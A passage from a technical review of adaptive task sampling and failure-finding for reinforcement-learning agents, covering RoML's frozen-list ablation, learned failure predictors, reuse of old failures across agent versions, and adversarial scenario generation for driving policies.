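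The navigation problem also shows that a sampler can return to the natural distribution without any reference samples, but it varied only one property. With ten properties, the weighted cut-off can become very unreliable. The robot experiments use the Beta family described earlier, in which $\phi = 0.5$ is the uniform distribution. Moving all ten parameters to 0.7 would reduce the effective size of a batch of proposal samples to about 0.4% of its actual size. RoML concentrated on the properties with the most effect, which would limit this loss, but natural samples are still a sensible precaution in these experiments.

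### The frozen list

For the ablation, Greenberg and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy sampler with one they call naive. It draws the first 100 tasks from the natural distribution, and for the rest of training it picks at random from the five of those that had the lowest returns. They ran it in four HalfCheetah settings. One varies the body's mass, head size and damping. The other three each vary a different random set of ten physical properties, scaling each property up or down by a factor of up to about 1.4.

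The table gives the CVaR over the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks, with the standard deviation over seeds. It also gives CVaR-ML's scores in the same settings, taken from the main experiments.

| Setting | VariBAD | Frozen list | RoML | CVaR-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 835 ± 30 | 839 ± 20 | 935 ± 17 | 76 ± 5 |
| Ten properties (a) | 1,126 ± 6 | 1,056 ± 34 | 1,227 ± 13 | 120 ± 11 |
| Ten properties (b) | 1,536 ± 39 | 1,340 ± 57 | 1,697 ± 24 | 141 ± 11 |
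| Ten properties (c) | 988 ± 13 | 978 ± 12 | 999 ± 20 | 81 ± 4 |

The frozen list did worse than RoML in every setting. In (a) and (b) it also did worse than plain VariBAD, by 6% and 13%, so practising on those five tasks was worse than not choosing tasks. In the body setting the frozen list made no difference, and in (c) neither sampler had much effect. VariBAD's mean return in (c) was 1,617, far above its CVaR, so some of those tasks are much harder than others. Perhaps the harder ones are hard for any policy, in which case extra practice could not help much.

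The obvious reading is that the list went stale, and it probably did. But it had at least three other handicaps.

The frozen list may have been wrong from the start, rather than going stale as the agent improved. An agent that has barely started training does badly on every task, so luck may mostly determine which five have the lowest returns. Greenberg and colleagues observe that in certain environments the hard tasks stand out only after the agent has learned a basic policy. If early returns are unrelated to later difficulty, the list is five random tasks, and there is a 77% chance that none of them belongs to the worst 5% for the trained agent.

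The list is also tiny, so after the first hundred tasks the agent practises on only five bodies for the rest of training. It can do well by recognising them, without learning to adapt to new ones. RoML fits a distribution, which generalises from the tasks it has seen to similar ones. A list of five tasks might therefore have worked just as badly even if it had been kept up to date.

The naive sampler's third handicap is that it drew no natural tasks after the first hundred, while RoML drew a fifth of its batch from the natural distribution in these settings. Some of RoML's advantage may come from that fifth rather than from refitting.

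CVaR-ML's results make it even less likely that up-to-date task selection alone explains RoML's advantage. CVaR-ML reselects its hard tasks in every batch using the current policy, yet it scored roughly a tenth of what the frozen list did. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that it failed because it learns from so few tasks at a time. It may also have failed because they ran each task only once per update, so the return used to measure a task's difficulty was the same one used for training. A hard task in which the agent happened to do well would therefore drop out of the update, which is the same blindness to success that GCVaR showed in the maze. RoML avoids this because its policy learns from every task it draws.

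The ablation shows that over-sampling a few apparently hard tasks is not enough to get RoML's gains. This matters because a fixed list of known failures is the first thing many trainers would try. The ablation doesn't measure how much performance suffers when a sampler that was once good isn't updated.

In language-model training, *DARE* (2026) compares ways of choosing prompts that a model currently solves about half the time. Two of the methods differ in little except whether they use earlier or current failure rates. On 200 held-out prompts, the success rates of randomly chosen prompts were 0.37 from the target on average. Choosing by earlier failure rates reduced the distance to 0.30, and choosing by current ones reduced it to 0.17. On mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, earlier rates did no better than random choice, at 0.162 for both, compared with 0.047 for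 current rates. The earlier rates therefore helped a little on average but were badly wrong about some prompts.

Some of that error may not come from age. A success rate measured on a few attempts is noisy even when it is new. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* that four tosses of a fair coin come up all heads or all tails one time in eight. The comparison also measures how well a method chooses prompts, and a worse choice doesn't necessarily produce a worse model.

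### A cleaner test

A cleaner test would freeze the proposal that RoML has already fitted. A trainer could run RoML normally and save the policy and the sampler after 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of training. From each checkpoint, a second run would continue with the proposal fixed, keeping the same distribution family, batch size and 20% of reference samples. A third run would continue with natural sampling. All three would start from the same policy, so any difference would come from the tasks drawn afterwards.

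If the frozen run performs as well as the normal one, the set of hard tasks has stopped shifting, or its shifts don't affect performance. If it performs worse than the normal run but better than natural sampling, the old information still helps. If it performs worse than natural sampling, the stale proposal is harmful, as the frozen list seemed to be in (a) and (b).

Two additions would help explain a loss. The first is needed because freezing RoML's proposal also freezes its objective. The trainer could keep refitting a proposal $q_t$ in the background while drawing tasks from the frozen one, and weight each task by $q_t(c)/q_{\text{frozen}}(c)$. The policy would then train for the current mixture of tasks using data from the old one. If this recovered the lost performance, the outdated objective caused the loss. Otherwise, the more likely cause is that the frozen proposal supplied too few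 of the tasks that had become hard.

The second addition is a run that replays the sequence of proposals from a different seed. Its proposals would still change during training, but not in response to the policy being trained. If this run matched RoML, the benefit would come from a good order of practice, which a trainer could fix in advance without tracking the individual agent.

The frozen runs alone would require the equivalent of 2.4 full training runs per seed, because the four checkpoints leave 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% of training to do. With 30 seeds, that is 72 full runs. Greenberg and colleagues' robot experiments took 12 to 72 hours each. This is a moderate amount of computation for a laboratory, and a few settings would be enough.

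Which settings are used for the comparison matters more than how many. In the regression test, where a model learns to fit sine waves, the sampler identified large amplitudes as the hard tasks almost immediately and stayed with them, so freezing it after a few refits should make no difference. Freezing would also matter little in the navigation problem, because rain no longer affects the agent once it takes the long route, and a proposal stuck on heavy rain is then harmless. The ten-property settings are better candidates because many different bodies could be the hardest at different points in training.

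How long the proposal stays frozen should matter too. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small enough policy update probably leaves the difficulty ranking of tasks unchanged. A proposal frozen for a few updates should then perform nearly as well as an updated one, and the test would show how quickly the gap grows after that.

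Even if a frozen sampler performs as well as an updating one, the hardest tasks may have shifted in a way that neither sampler could follow. Each Beta distribution in the robot experiments can lean towards only one end of a property's range. If very light and very heavy bodies were equally hard, the best fit would be the uniform distribution, however much harder both ends became. To catch this, the trainer should periodically test the agent on a large natural sample of tasks and record which ones make up the worst 5%.

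## Whether an earlier agent's failures predict a later agent's

RoML's frozen list did badly, but it held only five tasks and dated from the start of training, so that result doesn't show whether an old record of failures helps predict a later agent's. Two experiments on safety testing, from 2018 and 2020, address the question more directly. Testers face it whenever developers give them a new version of a system they have already tested. Running the new version is expensive, so they would like to use the old results to decide where to look for failures.

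### Borrowing failures from weaker versions

A nearly reliable agent produces few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fell so rarely that fitting a model of its falls would have taken more episodes than training the humanoid did. They therefore used what they call a continuation approach, learning from the same agent at earlier stages of training, when it fell more often.

For each training episode they recorded the context $c$, the stage of training $t$ and whether the agent failed. For the humanoid they also recorded how much random noise the training method had added to its actions. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, $\hat f(c,t)$. They left out the start of training, when the agent fails very often, and used the last 150,000 episodes in one domain and the last 200,000 in the other. The training run had already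 produced all of this data, so they did not need to run extra episodes.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) deals with the same shortage of failures by loosening the definition of failure, whereas continuation keeps the definition and uses weaker agents, which fail more often. Uesato and colleagues argue that CEM would not have worked for them because their failure signal was binary. An episode in which the humanoid nearly fell got the same score as one in which it stood still, so CEM had no worst-scoring share of episodes to fit.

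To find a failure quickly, they drew a pool of contexts from the natural distribution, ran the agent in the one with the predictor's highest risk estimate, and repeated this with new pools until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they built a proposal from the predictor by drawing contexts from $p$ and keeping each one with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(c,t)}$. If the predictor is right, the kept contexts follow the least-variance proposal. Rejecting a context takes little compute because it requires only a prediction, without running an episode.

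In the first domain, a car drives round a simulated race track. The context is the shape of the track, and touching a wall counts as a failure. In the second domain, the context is the humanoid's starting pose, drawn from about 60 million poses, and the humanoid fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Uesato and colleagues trained five agents in each domain. The table gives the median number of episodes each search needed to find one failure.

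| Search | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying contexts that caused failures in training | No failures found | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

The median speed-up over natural sampling was 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. Finding a fall took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for natural sampling.

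The middle row matters for anyone who keeps a list of known failures. On the humanoid, old failures were about eleven times as likely as random poses to make the agent fall, but the poses the predictor chose were about 300 times as likely as the old failures to do so. An agent can learn to handle the poses that once made it fall and still fall from similar ones. The driving result is weaker evidence because the agents had trained on harder tracks than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused crashes could have come up in it.

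### What has to stay the same

Uesato and colleagues explain their key assumption with an idealised case in which the failure probability splits into two factors:

$$f_\theta(c) = g(c)\,h(\theta).$$

Here $g(c)$ is how hard the context is for every version of the agent, and $h(\theta)$ is how failure-prone the version is overall. A version that fails a thousand times as often provides a thousand times as many examples for learning $g$. A change in $h$ alone does not change the ideal proposal, because $h$ cancels when the proposal is normalised. Nor does $h$ affect which context in a pool ranks highest, so the predictor can be badly wrong about $h$ without harm.

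They don't expect real agents to split so neatly. Because the network receives the stage of training as an input, it can learn, given enough data, that some contexts get easier faster than others. They acknowledge that the method fails if the tested agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors.

A fast search doesn't prove that the assumption holds, as the earlier example with two hazards shows. After training, the agent fails in 2% of A episodes and 40% of B episodes. A predictor still based on the old policy would rank A as the worse hazard, so the search would test only A and need about 50 episodes per failure. Natural sampling would need about 240. The search would therefore find failures nearly five times faster than natural sampling without ever testing B, which accounts for 95% of the failures.

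Estimating the failure rate is a harder test, because a proposal that neglects a large region will usually produce an estimate that is too low. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 with it and 510,000 without it. They had measured the true rates separately with millions of natural episodes. A predictor that missed half of the failures could have met that tolerance, but one that missed more than two thirds could not. The predictor also needed fewer episodes when they tightened the tolerance.

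They also took several precautions against a wrong predictor. They chose tests from a random pool of 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, which spreads the tests out more than always running the context with the highest predicted risk. Taking the square root of the predicted risk keeps more episodes on contexts that the predictor underrates, and a smaller exponent would keep even more. For the humanoid, they designed the predictor to give higher risks to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running natural sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

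The caution about large pools was unnecessary in these domains. Using pools ten times larger, which means relying more on the predictor, cut the median search from 5 episodes to 3 for driving and from 33 to 11 for the humanoid.

The predictor's data ran up to the end of training, though, so it included data from versions close to the ones under test. For the humanoid searches, Uesato and colleagues tested the most reliable saved version of each agent, which was often not the last, because the failure rate went up and down during training. Some of the predictor's data could therefore have come from versions later than the one tested. The experiment shows that pooling failures across much of a training run works well, but it doesn't show how quickly a predictor goes out of date once the data stops.

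### Ten versions of one system, and systems that fail differently

In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) study successive versions of a system under test. They use reinforcement learning to train a search agent to make the system fail. The agent controls the environment at every step, including things like a pedestrian's movements, rather than choosing only a starting context. Its reward is 1 for causing a failure, plus a small term that favours likely events over unlikely ones.

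They compare two kinds of sequence. In the first, a single system improves. One example is an agent that crosses a grid to reach a reward while avoiding an opponent, saved ten times during a million training steps. The other is a car approaching a pedestrian, with a blind spot centred 20° off its heading. The car follows fixed rules, so they imitate learning by narrowing the blind spot from 30° to 6° over ten versions.

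In the second kind of sequence, the systems are about equally able but fail in different places. Each grid has its own walls and rewards, and each car has a blind spot 3° to 9° wide in a random direction up to 30° to either side. Nine cars were chosen from 30 because they differed substantially, meaning that the best search for one did poorly on another.

The search agent learns an action value $Q(s,x)$, the reward it can expect if it applies disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Corso and Kochenderfer tried four ways of learning it for a new system. One starts from scratch. The second, fine-tuning, takes the network from the previous system and retrains only its last layer. The third uses all earlier solutions at once:

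$$\hat Q(s,x) = w_0(s)\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) + \sum_{i} w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,x).$$

The $Q_i$ are the earlier solutions, $Q_{\text{new}}$ is a new network that learns from scratch, and the weights $w$ sum to 1. Since the weights depend on the state, the search agent can rely on an old solution where it still applies and ignore it elsewhere. The fourth method also learns a linear transformation of each old solution's inputs and outputs, so it can reuse, for example, a mirror image of an old attack.

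| Sequence | Fine-tuning | Weighting earlier solutions | Weighting with transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving grid agent | Ends below scratch | Up to 50% fewer steps on some versions | Slightly slower than plain weighting |
| Shrinking blind spot | Keeps up with scratch | Over ten times fewer steps on some versions | Similar to plain weighting |
| Different grids | Ends below scratch | Slower than scratch | Up to 50% fewer steps |
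| Different blind spots | Ends below scratch | Better final result than scratch | Better again |

The steps are those needed to reach a level just above the best that training from scratch attains. All the methods that reuse earlier solutions, including fine-tuning, began well ahead of training from scratch, but fine-tuning later stopped improving too soon.

Corso and Kochenderfer explain this by saying that retraining the last layer leaves too little room to adapt. In their network, that layer receives 16 numbers that summarise the state, and retraining can only change how it weights them. If the old summary doesn't distinguish a pedestrian at 10° from one at 25°, because both were in the old blind spot, no choice of weights will let the search agent treat them differently.

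So the result is more about a particular way of fine-tuning than about the value of old failures. A cross-entropy sampler that starts each round from the previous round's parameters has an advantage because refitting can change all of them. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) takes this approach. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) also adds the failures it finds to the training scenarios, as the earlier paper does.

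### When old failures contain the new ones

Knowing where an earlier car fails is most useful when the blind spot shrinks. The first car's blind spot is 30° wide, from 5° to 35°, and the last car's is 6° wide, from 17° to 23°, so the first contains the last. A tester who searched only the first car's blind spot would miss nothing, though only a fifth of it would still be dangerous.

Failures from a more recent version are a better guide to where the current one fails, but even the previous version's failures become less useful as the agent improves. If the blind spot narrows in equal steps, the second version keeps 91% of the first one's blind spot, while the tenth keeps 69% of the ninth's. This fits with another of Corso and Kochenderfer's findings, that earlier solutions gave less of a head start as a system improved.

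Among the cars with different blind spots, old failures usually include none of the new ones. Two blind spots drawn at random from the ranges above overlap only about one time in five, even without selecting cars that differ. Still, the head start tended to grow with the number of earlier cars. Corso and Kochenderfer suggest that a longer history is more likely to include a car that resembles the new one. The latest failures are the best guide for a system that improves steadily, but older ones may also be worth keeping if the system's failures move around.

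Old knowledge can also make a search worse than no knowledge would, which transfer learning researchers call negative transfer. On the different grids, for example, plain weighting was slower than learning from scratch, even though it included a network learning from scratch, because the search agent first had to discover that the old solutions were useless. The harm can last longer with a sampler. A search agent that follows bad advice finds out that the attack fails, but a sampler may never draw the contexts that would correct it.

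The defensive mixtures that Corso and colleagues use to estimate failure rates could also include proposals fitted to successive versions of an agent, which would limit the harm from outdated proposals. With $M$ equally weighted components, the mixture needs at most about $M$ times as many episodes to estimate the rate of a rare failure as its best component would alone. Keeping nine useless old proposals alongside one good one would therefore multiply the number of episodes by about ten at most. The bound gives no useful guarantee for a hazard that none of the components covers well.

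Neither of the two early studies shows which kind of change is typical of real agents. Corso and Kochenderfer built the containment into their car and the differences into their comparable systems. For the improving grid agent, they report how well the searches performed but not which failures the searches found.

### Running the old failures again

Recent work has measured how much an earlier agent's failures overlap with a later agent's. Following Uesato and colleagues, Biagiola and Tonella built INDAGO, a testing tool that trains a failure predictor on an agent's own training log and searches for contexts with high predicted risk. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends INDAGO to search for varied tests as well as likely failures. A training log records what the agent did during training, but in earlier evaluations of such tools, researchers assumed the finished agent would produce the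 same outcomes.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran most of the logged contexts with the finished agent. One agent parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one, DonkeyCar, steers along a road using camera images. The shares in the last two rows are estimates from their counts and failure rates.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
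| Failed in training, pass now | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passed in training, fail now | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate now | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Old failures that still fail | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Current failures that also failed before | 70% | 43% | 56% |

The second-to-last row shows that old failures help testers find current ones efficiently. In the parking task, a context that failed during training was about 28 times as likely to fail now as a typical one. It was six times as likely for the humanoid and five times for DonkeyCar. The last row matters for safety, because a tester who ran only the old failures would have missed 30% to 57% of the current ones.

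Some of these changes are due to luck. Each context was run only once in training and once afterwards, and a context in which the agent fails half the time will often switch between failure and success by chance. Luck alone should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. The parking agent clearly improved, since 71 contexts changed from failure to success and only 20 changed the other way. The humanoid's counts, 439 and 406, are close enough for luck to explain. Its failures may not have moved at all, or about as many new ones may have appeared as old ones disappeared. Running each context ten times with both versions of the agent would distinguish these two possibilities.

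Xu and colleagues also tested how well predictors trained on outcomes from the agent's training rank the finished agent's outcomes. They measured the chance that a failing context gets a higher score than a passing one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. In the three domains, INDAGO's small neural network scored 0.65, 0.71 and 0.70 on held-out outcomes from training, and 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69 on the finished agent's. Their own system, DreamTest, which predicts how an episode will unfold before judging whether it fails, scored 0.83, 0.81 and 0.83 on the outcomes from training, and 0.82, 0.80 and 0.83 on the finished agent's.

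These scores should have dropped if the failures had moved to different parts of the context space. Individual contexts switched between success and failure, but the kinds of context that cause failures stayed roughly the same, which supports Uesato and colleagues' assumption in three more domains. INDAGO's scores barely changed, but they were not high to begin with, so they had less room to drop. DreamTest's scores started high and also barely changed.

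Using old failures as starting points for a search gave mixed results. In the parking task, the best method adjusted recorded failures step by step towards higher predicted risk. It found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 tests, compared with 6.6 from ranking a fresh pool of contexts. On DonkeyCar, ranking a fresh pool found 12.2 new failures, compared with 3.8 for a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to old failures and keeps the most promising. The genetic algorithm produced about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures already in the log.

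Xu and colleagues think their predictor's accuracy may have made this worse. The predictor correctly identified the area around each known crash as dangerous, so nothing drove the search elsewhere. A sampler that is refitted to its own worst episodes carries the same risk, and a raw count of failures would hide the problem.

### Correcting a predictor from another agent

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, measured how much accuracy a predictor loses when it comes from a different agent, and how quickly testing can restore that accuracy. In PredatorPrey, where three agents hunt a fourth, and CoopNavi, where three agents move to landmarks without colliding, the predictors came from different versions of the tested agent. In BipedalWalker, a walking task, they came from agents that used different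 learning algorithms.

The scores below are average precision, roughly the share of flagged contexts that really fail, averaged over all cut-offs. The last two columns are for predictors corrected with 10,000 tests of the new agent.

| Task | Predictors from two other agents | Predictor from the same agent | Fine-tuned | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredatorPrey | 0.081, 0.074 | 0.151 | 0.104 | 0.146 |
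| CoopNavi | 0.119, 0.306 | 0.668 | 0.213 | 0.541 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.182, 0.123 | 0.214 | 0.208 | 0.223 |

The loss from using another agent's predictor varied widely. In CoopNavi, predictors from two other versions had less than half and less than a fifth of the precision of the agent's own. In BipedalWalker, the better of the two borrowed predictors was nearly as good as the agent's own, despite the different algorithm. Sharing a training lineage therefore doesn't guarantee that failures carry over, and in these tasks it was a poor indicator that they would.

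Yang and colleagues corrected a predictor by either fine-tuning one of the borrowed ones on the new results or adjusting the weights of a mixture of three. The mixture did better after 10,000 tests because it has only three numbers to learn. This resembles Corso and Kochenderfer's finding, but one of the three predictors came from the tested agent itself, and the method mostly learned to pick that one. Testers of a new version would not normally have such a predictor. Fine-tuning started without one, and after 150,000 tests it reached 0.156, 0.592 and 0.267, about as good as the agent's own predictor or better in two tasks and close to it in the third. Since Yang and colleagues retrained the predictor without freezing its earlier layers, this also suggests that fine-tuning doesn't have to end up worse than training from scratch.

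A fixed share of the tests use reference samples, and the rest use contexts whose predicted risk is above a threshold. In BipedalWalker, with no reference samples, average precision rose from 0.182 to 0.233 after 25,000 tests, then fell to 0.201 by the end. The share of truly failing contexts that the predictor flagged fell from 41% at the start to 4% at the end. With 20% reference samples, average precision reached 0.267 and the predictor still flagged 27% of the failing contexts. The final difference in average precision was smaller in PredatorPrey (0.127 with no reference samples, 0.156 with 20%) and slight in CoopNavi.

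This is some of the most direct evidence that reference samples keep an adaptive sampler from narrowing to what it has already learned. The tested agent did not change during the experiment, so the narrowing came entirely from the sampler's choice of data.

Behavioural signs of failure may carry over between agents better than the contexts in which failures occur. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts a robot's failures from how much it revises its plan between steps and how large its movements are. A detector trained on one robot policy, GR00T, and applied unchanged to another, $\pi_{0.5}$, ranked failures above successes 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the type of task. That is better than chance but not good enough to rely on. The detector was also transferred from simulation to a real robot with the same policy, where it was right in 11 of 24 trials and the two rival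 detectors did worse.

### New failures, and old ones nobody had found

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, points out that a failure first found in the latest version may also exist in earlier ones, so the last update did not necessarily cause it. The survey recommends recording the exact conditions and testing saved earlier versions under them. The result determines what to fix. If the old version also fails, the sampler had poor coverage, and if it passes, the policy has lost a skill.

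The Go experiments in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) show why it is hard to tell from the latest version of an agent alone whether earlier failures predict later ones. The researchers repeatedly trained an adversary to beat a strong Go program, then trained the program to withstand it. After all the rounds, they could still train a new adversary that beat the final program, so the known attacks did not include all the future ones. But the last attack may also have worked against the original program, in which case the weakness had not moved and the earlier adversaries had found easier weaknesses first. Playing the last adversary against each saved version of the program would show whether the weakness was there from the start or appeared during training.

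*Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns one known driving failure into a family of related scenarios. Engineers can run these again after an update to see whether the cause of the failure persists, weakens or disappears. This is more reliable than replaying only the original scenario, because a driving policy that has memorised one scenario may still fail in similar ones. The method can only track failures that someone has already found.

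*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) searches for scenarios in which an updated system behaves better or worse than its predecessor. This method is better suited to finding regions that an update has reopened, because it compares both versions in the same scenario and does not start from a list of old failures. It can miss a hazard that both versions handle equally badly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a net gain can hide new failures in cases the previous version solved. It proposes that developers record which version each safety check applied to and mark the check as stale when that version changes.

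Rechecking known failures leaves less time to look for new ones. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) learns how to divide effort between the two. It improves the software around a language-model agent by sorting failures into patterns, then choosing at each step whether to work on a known pattern or look for others. It favours repair while there are still promising weaknesses to fix, and discovery once few are left. Replacing this choice with a fixed schedule lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 4.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 8.3 on another.

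## Driving policies trained against scenarios generated for their current weaknesses

Rerunning known failures covers only the hazards already found. Researchers who train driving policies in simulation often generate new dangerous scenarios instead, targeting the current policy's weaknesses. In closed-loop adversarial training, they train the policy on these scenarios and then generate new ones against the improved policy. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the present form of this approach. Its generator took about three seconds per scenario, compared with two and a half minutes for the best earlier one, which made it practical to keep generating scenarios throughout training.

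The context in these studies is a short traffic scene, usually a recorded one in which the generator changes another car's path. Researchers call the changed path an attack, even when it is only a careless lane change.

### How the generator follows the policy

Zhang and colleagues took 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic. Their generator keeps the first second of a scene and replaces the next eight seconds of one other car's movement. A traffic model trained on ordinary driving proposes 32 paths for that car. The generator checks each path against the agent's last five drives through the scene and picks the path $y$ with the highest score

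$$P(y)\sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j\,\alpha^{k_j(y)}.$$

Here $P(y)$ is the traffic model's probability for the path, $P_j$ is the policy's probability for drive $j$, and $k_j(y)$ is the time step at which the path and the drive first collide. A drive that never collides with the path adds nothing. The factor $\alpha = 0.99$ slightly discounts later collisions, which are harder to predict.

Suppose a sudden cut-in has a probability of 0.05 and would hit the agent in all five of its recent drives, while a slow drift across the lane marking has a probability of 0.20 and would hit it in one. If the drives count equally and we ignore the discount, the cut-in scores 0.05 × 5/5 = 0.05 and the drift scores 0.20 × 1/5 = 0.04, so the generator picks the cut-in. Once the agent has learned to brake for the cut-in, and it would hit the agent in only one of the five latest drives, its score drops to 0.05 × 1/5 =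 0.01 and the generator switches to the drift.

The score multiplies how common a path is by how dangerous it is for the current agent, as the ideal proposal does. But the generator always picks the highest-scoring path instead of sampling paths in proportion to their scores. In any one scene, the agent therefore gets no practice against the second-highest-scoring path until that path scores highest.

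Training never changes the traffic model. Only the choice among the model's 32 proposals adapts to the policy, and it does so with a lag. A typical run of a million simulator steps, at ten steps a second, contains roughly 12,000 episodes. With 400 training scenes drawn at random, each scene comes up about 30 times, so the policy's last five drives in a scene span about a sixth of the run.

### Attacks fixed before training

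Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison that follow-up work mostly omits. They trained the same kind of agent in four ways and tested each one on 100 held-out scenes, once with the recorded traffic and once with attacks generated against the trained policy.

| Training scenarios | Crash rate in recorded traffic | Crash rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% |
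| Attacks built by simple rules | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| Attacks generated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% |

On both tests, the fixed attacks achieved about two fifths of the reduction that the updated ones did, so a fixed set was still useful here, unlike RoML's frozen list of tasks.

Not all of that difference comes from staleness. The generator aimed the fixed attacks at the recorded human driver's path, so they never matched this agent, even at the start. The fixed set was also less varied, since the updated generator could produce a new attack on each visit to a scene. Freezing the generator partway through training, as suggested for RoML's sampler, would separate these effects here too.

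### Why uniform sampling wastes episodes

Zhang and colleagues fit the attack to the policy but pick the scene at random. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that picking scenes at random wastes more of the training as the policy improves, because most scenes become easy. Their system, AlignADV, chooses attacks the same way but adds a sampler for the scenes.

Suppose the agent fails in 5% of episodes on the easier four fifths of a scenario library and in 60% on the rest. Uniform sampling puts 80% of episodes on scenarios the agent has nearly mastered, and 16% of episodes end in failure. Sampling in proportion to the failure rate puts 75% of episodes on the harder fifth, and 46% end in failure.

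Mei and colleagues do this with predicted failure rates. If $\hat p(c)$ is the predicted chance that the current policy succeeds in scenario $c$, the sampler draws $c$ with a probability proportional to

$$W(c) = 1-\hat p(c).$$

If every scenario in the library is equally common, this is the ideal proposal distribution for sampling failures, except that it uses a predicted failure rate instead of the true one. As in RoML, training doesn't use importance weights to correct for the over-sampling, so the objective changes whenever the scores change.

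Mei and colleagues call a scenario learnable if it is hard for the current policy but possible to solve. The weight measures only how hard it is. A scenario with a 1% chance of success gets almost twice the weight of one with a 50% chance, even though the agent may learn more from the second. The generator has to ensure that scenarios can be solved.

### Re-scoring the library

The library starts with 382 recorded scenes and can hold up to five attacks for each, for a maximum of 2,292 scenarios. The sampler re-scores every scenario in the library every 25,000 steps, or 40 times in a million-step run, and keeps the proposal fixed in between. The agent drives only about 300 episodes in each interval, so running a full library at each re-scoring to see where the agent still fails would take more than seven times as much simulation as the training itself.

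Mei and colleagues therefore use a neural network to predict the outcomes. For each scenario, it combines three kinds of information:

1. A "behavioural fingerprint" of the policy, which is the steering and acceleration it would choose in 149 standard situations, some typical and some close to a collision.
2. The actions that the current policy would choose in 20 moments saved from an earlier drive through the scenario, including the most dangerous ones.
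3. Estimates of how well those actions would turn out, from the policy's own critics and from the critics of two expert policies trained beforehand. The experts are there because a policy's own critics tend to be too optimistic early in training.

The researchers trained this predictor before the main run, on drives by policies saved at different stages of learning. Each training example paired saved moments from one version of the policy with the outcome from the next version. The predictor learned to predict a new policy's outcomes from its predecessor's drives, which addresses the one-update delay that Wen and colleagues studied.

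It ranked a success above a failure 79% of the time, compared with 67% for the best simple rule, which used only the lowest value estimate. Of the 10% of cases it rated most likely to fail, 88.5% failed. Removing the fingerprint lowered these results only slightly, from 79% to 78% and from 88.5% to 87.4%. This may be because the fingerprint mainly measures overall ability, which cancels out of the proposal. The fingerprint alone predicted a policy's average success rate to within about two percentage points.

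The predictor stays frozen during the main run, so its scores change only because its inputs do. A policy that becomes better than every policy in the predictor's data may fail in ways that the data doesn't cover. Mei and colleagues suggest updating the predictor alongside the policy as future work.

### Solved, discarded and unsolvable scenarios

The sampler keeps a scenario after the agent solves it. The scenario's weight falls towards zero as predicted success approaches one, and can rise again at a later re-scoring if the policy loses the skill. In principle, re-scoring can detect that a failure has returned before the agent drives the scenario again, which OFFER and CeSoR cannot do. But the prediction relies on moments from an earlier drive, which may be very old if the sampler rarely draws that scenario.

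Each scene holds at most five attacks. When the generator adds a sixth, the system deletes the oldest, whether or not the agent has solved it. The chance that an episode triggers a new attack rises from zero to 90% by the middle of training and stays there. Over 12,000 episodes, the generator produces about 8,000 attacks, or 21 per scene. In the second half of the run, the average attack lasts less than a fifth of the run. Turnover is fastest in the scenes the sampler draws most, which are those where it predicts the most failures.

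When an episode triggers a new attack, the agent trains on that attack instead of the scenario the sampler drew. From midway through the run, only one episode in ten repeats a stored scenario. The scores then mostly determine which scenes receive new attacks, and the agent rarely encounters an old attack again.

Unsolvable scenarios are especially risky for a sampler that favours failures, because their predicted success never rises. Before any correction, about 4% of the traffic model's proposed attacks were unsolvable. If the agent fails in 15% of the other scenarios, an accurate sampler uses 22% of its episodes on unavoidable crashes. When the agent's failure rate in those other scenarios falls to 5%, that share rises to 45%.

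To prevent this, Mei and colleagues had a rule-based expert drive against the proposed attacks. The expert had access to the future position of every other vehicle. An attack counted as solvable if the expert completed at least 85% of the route without a collision. The researchers then fine-tuned the traffic model on pairs of attacks to favor the solvable one in each pair. This reduced the number of unsolvable attacks from 606 to 20, or 0.13% of the total. In the example, these would take up 2.5% of the episodes instead of 45%. The attacks remained nearly as varied and about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after fine-tuning.

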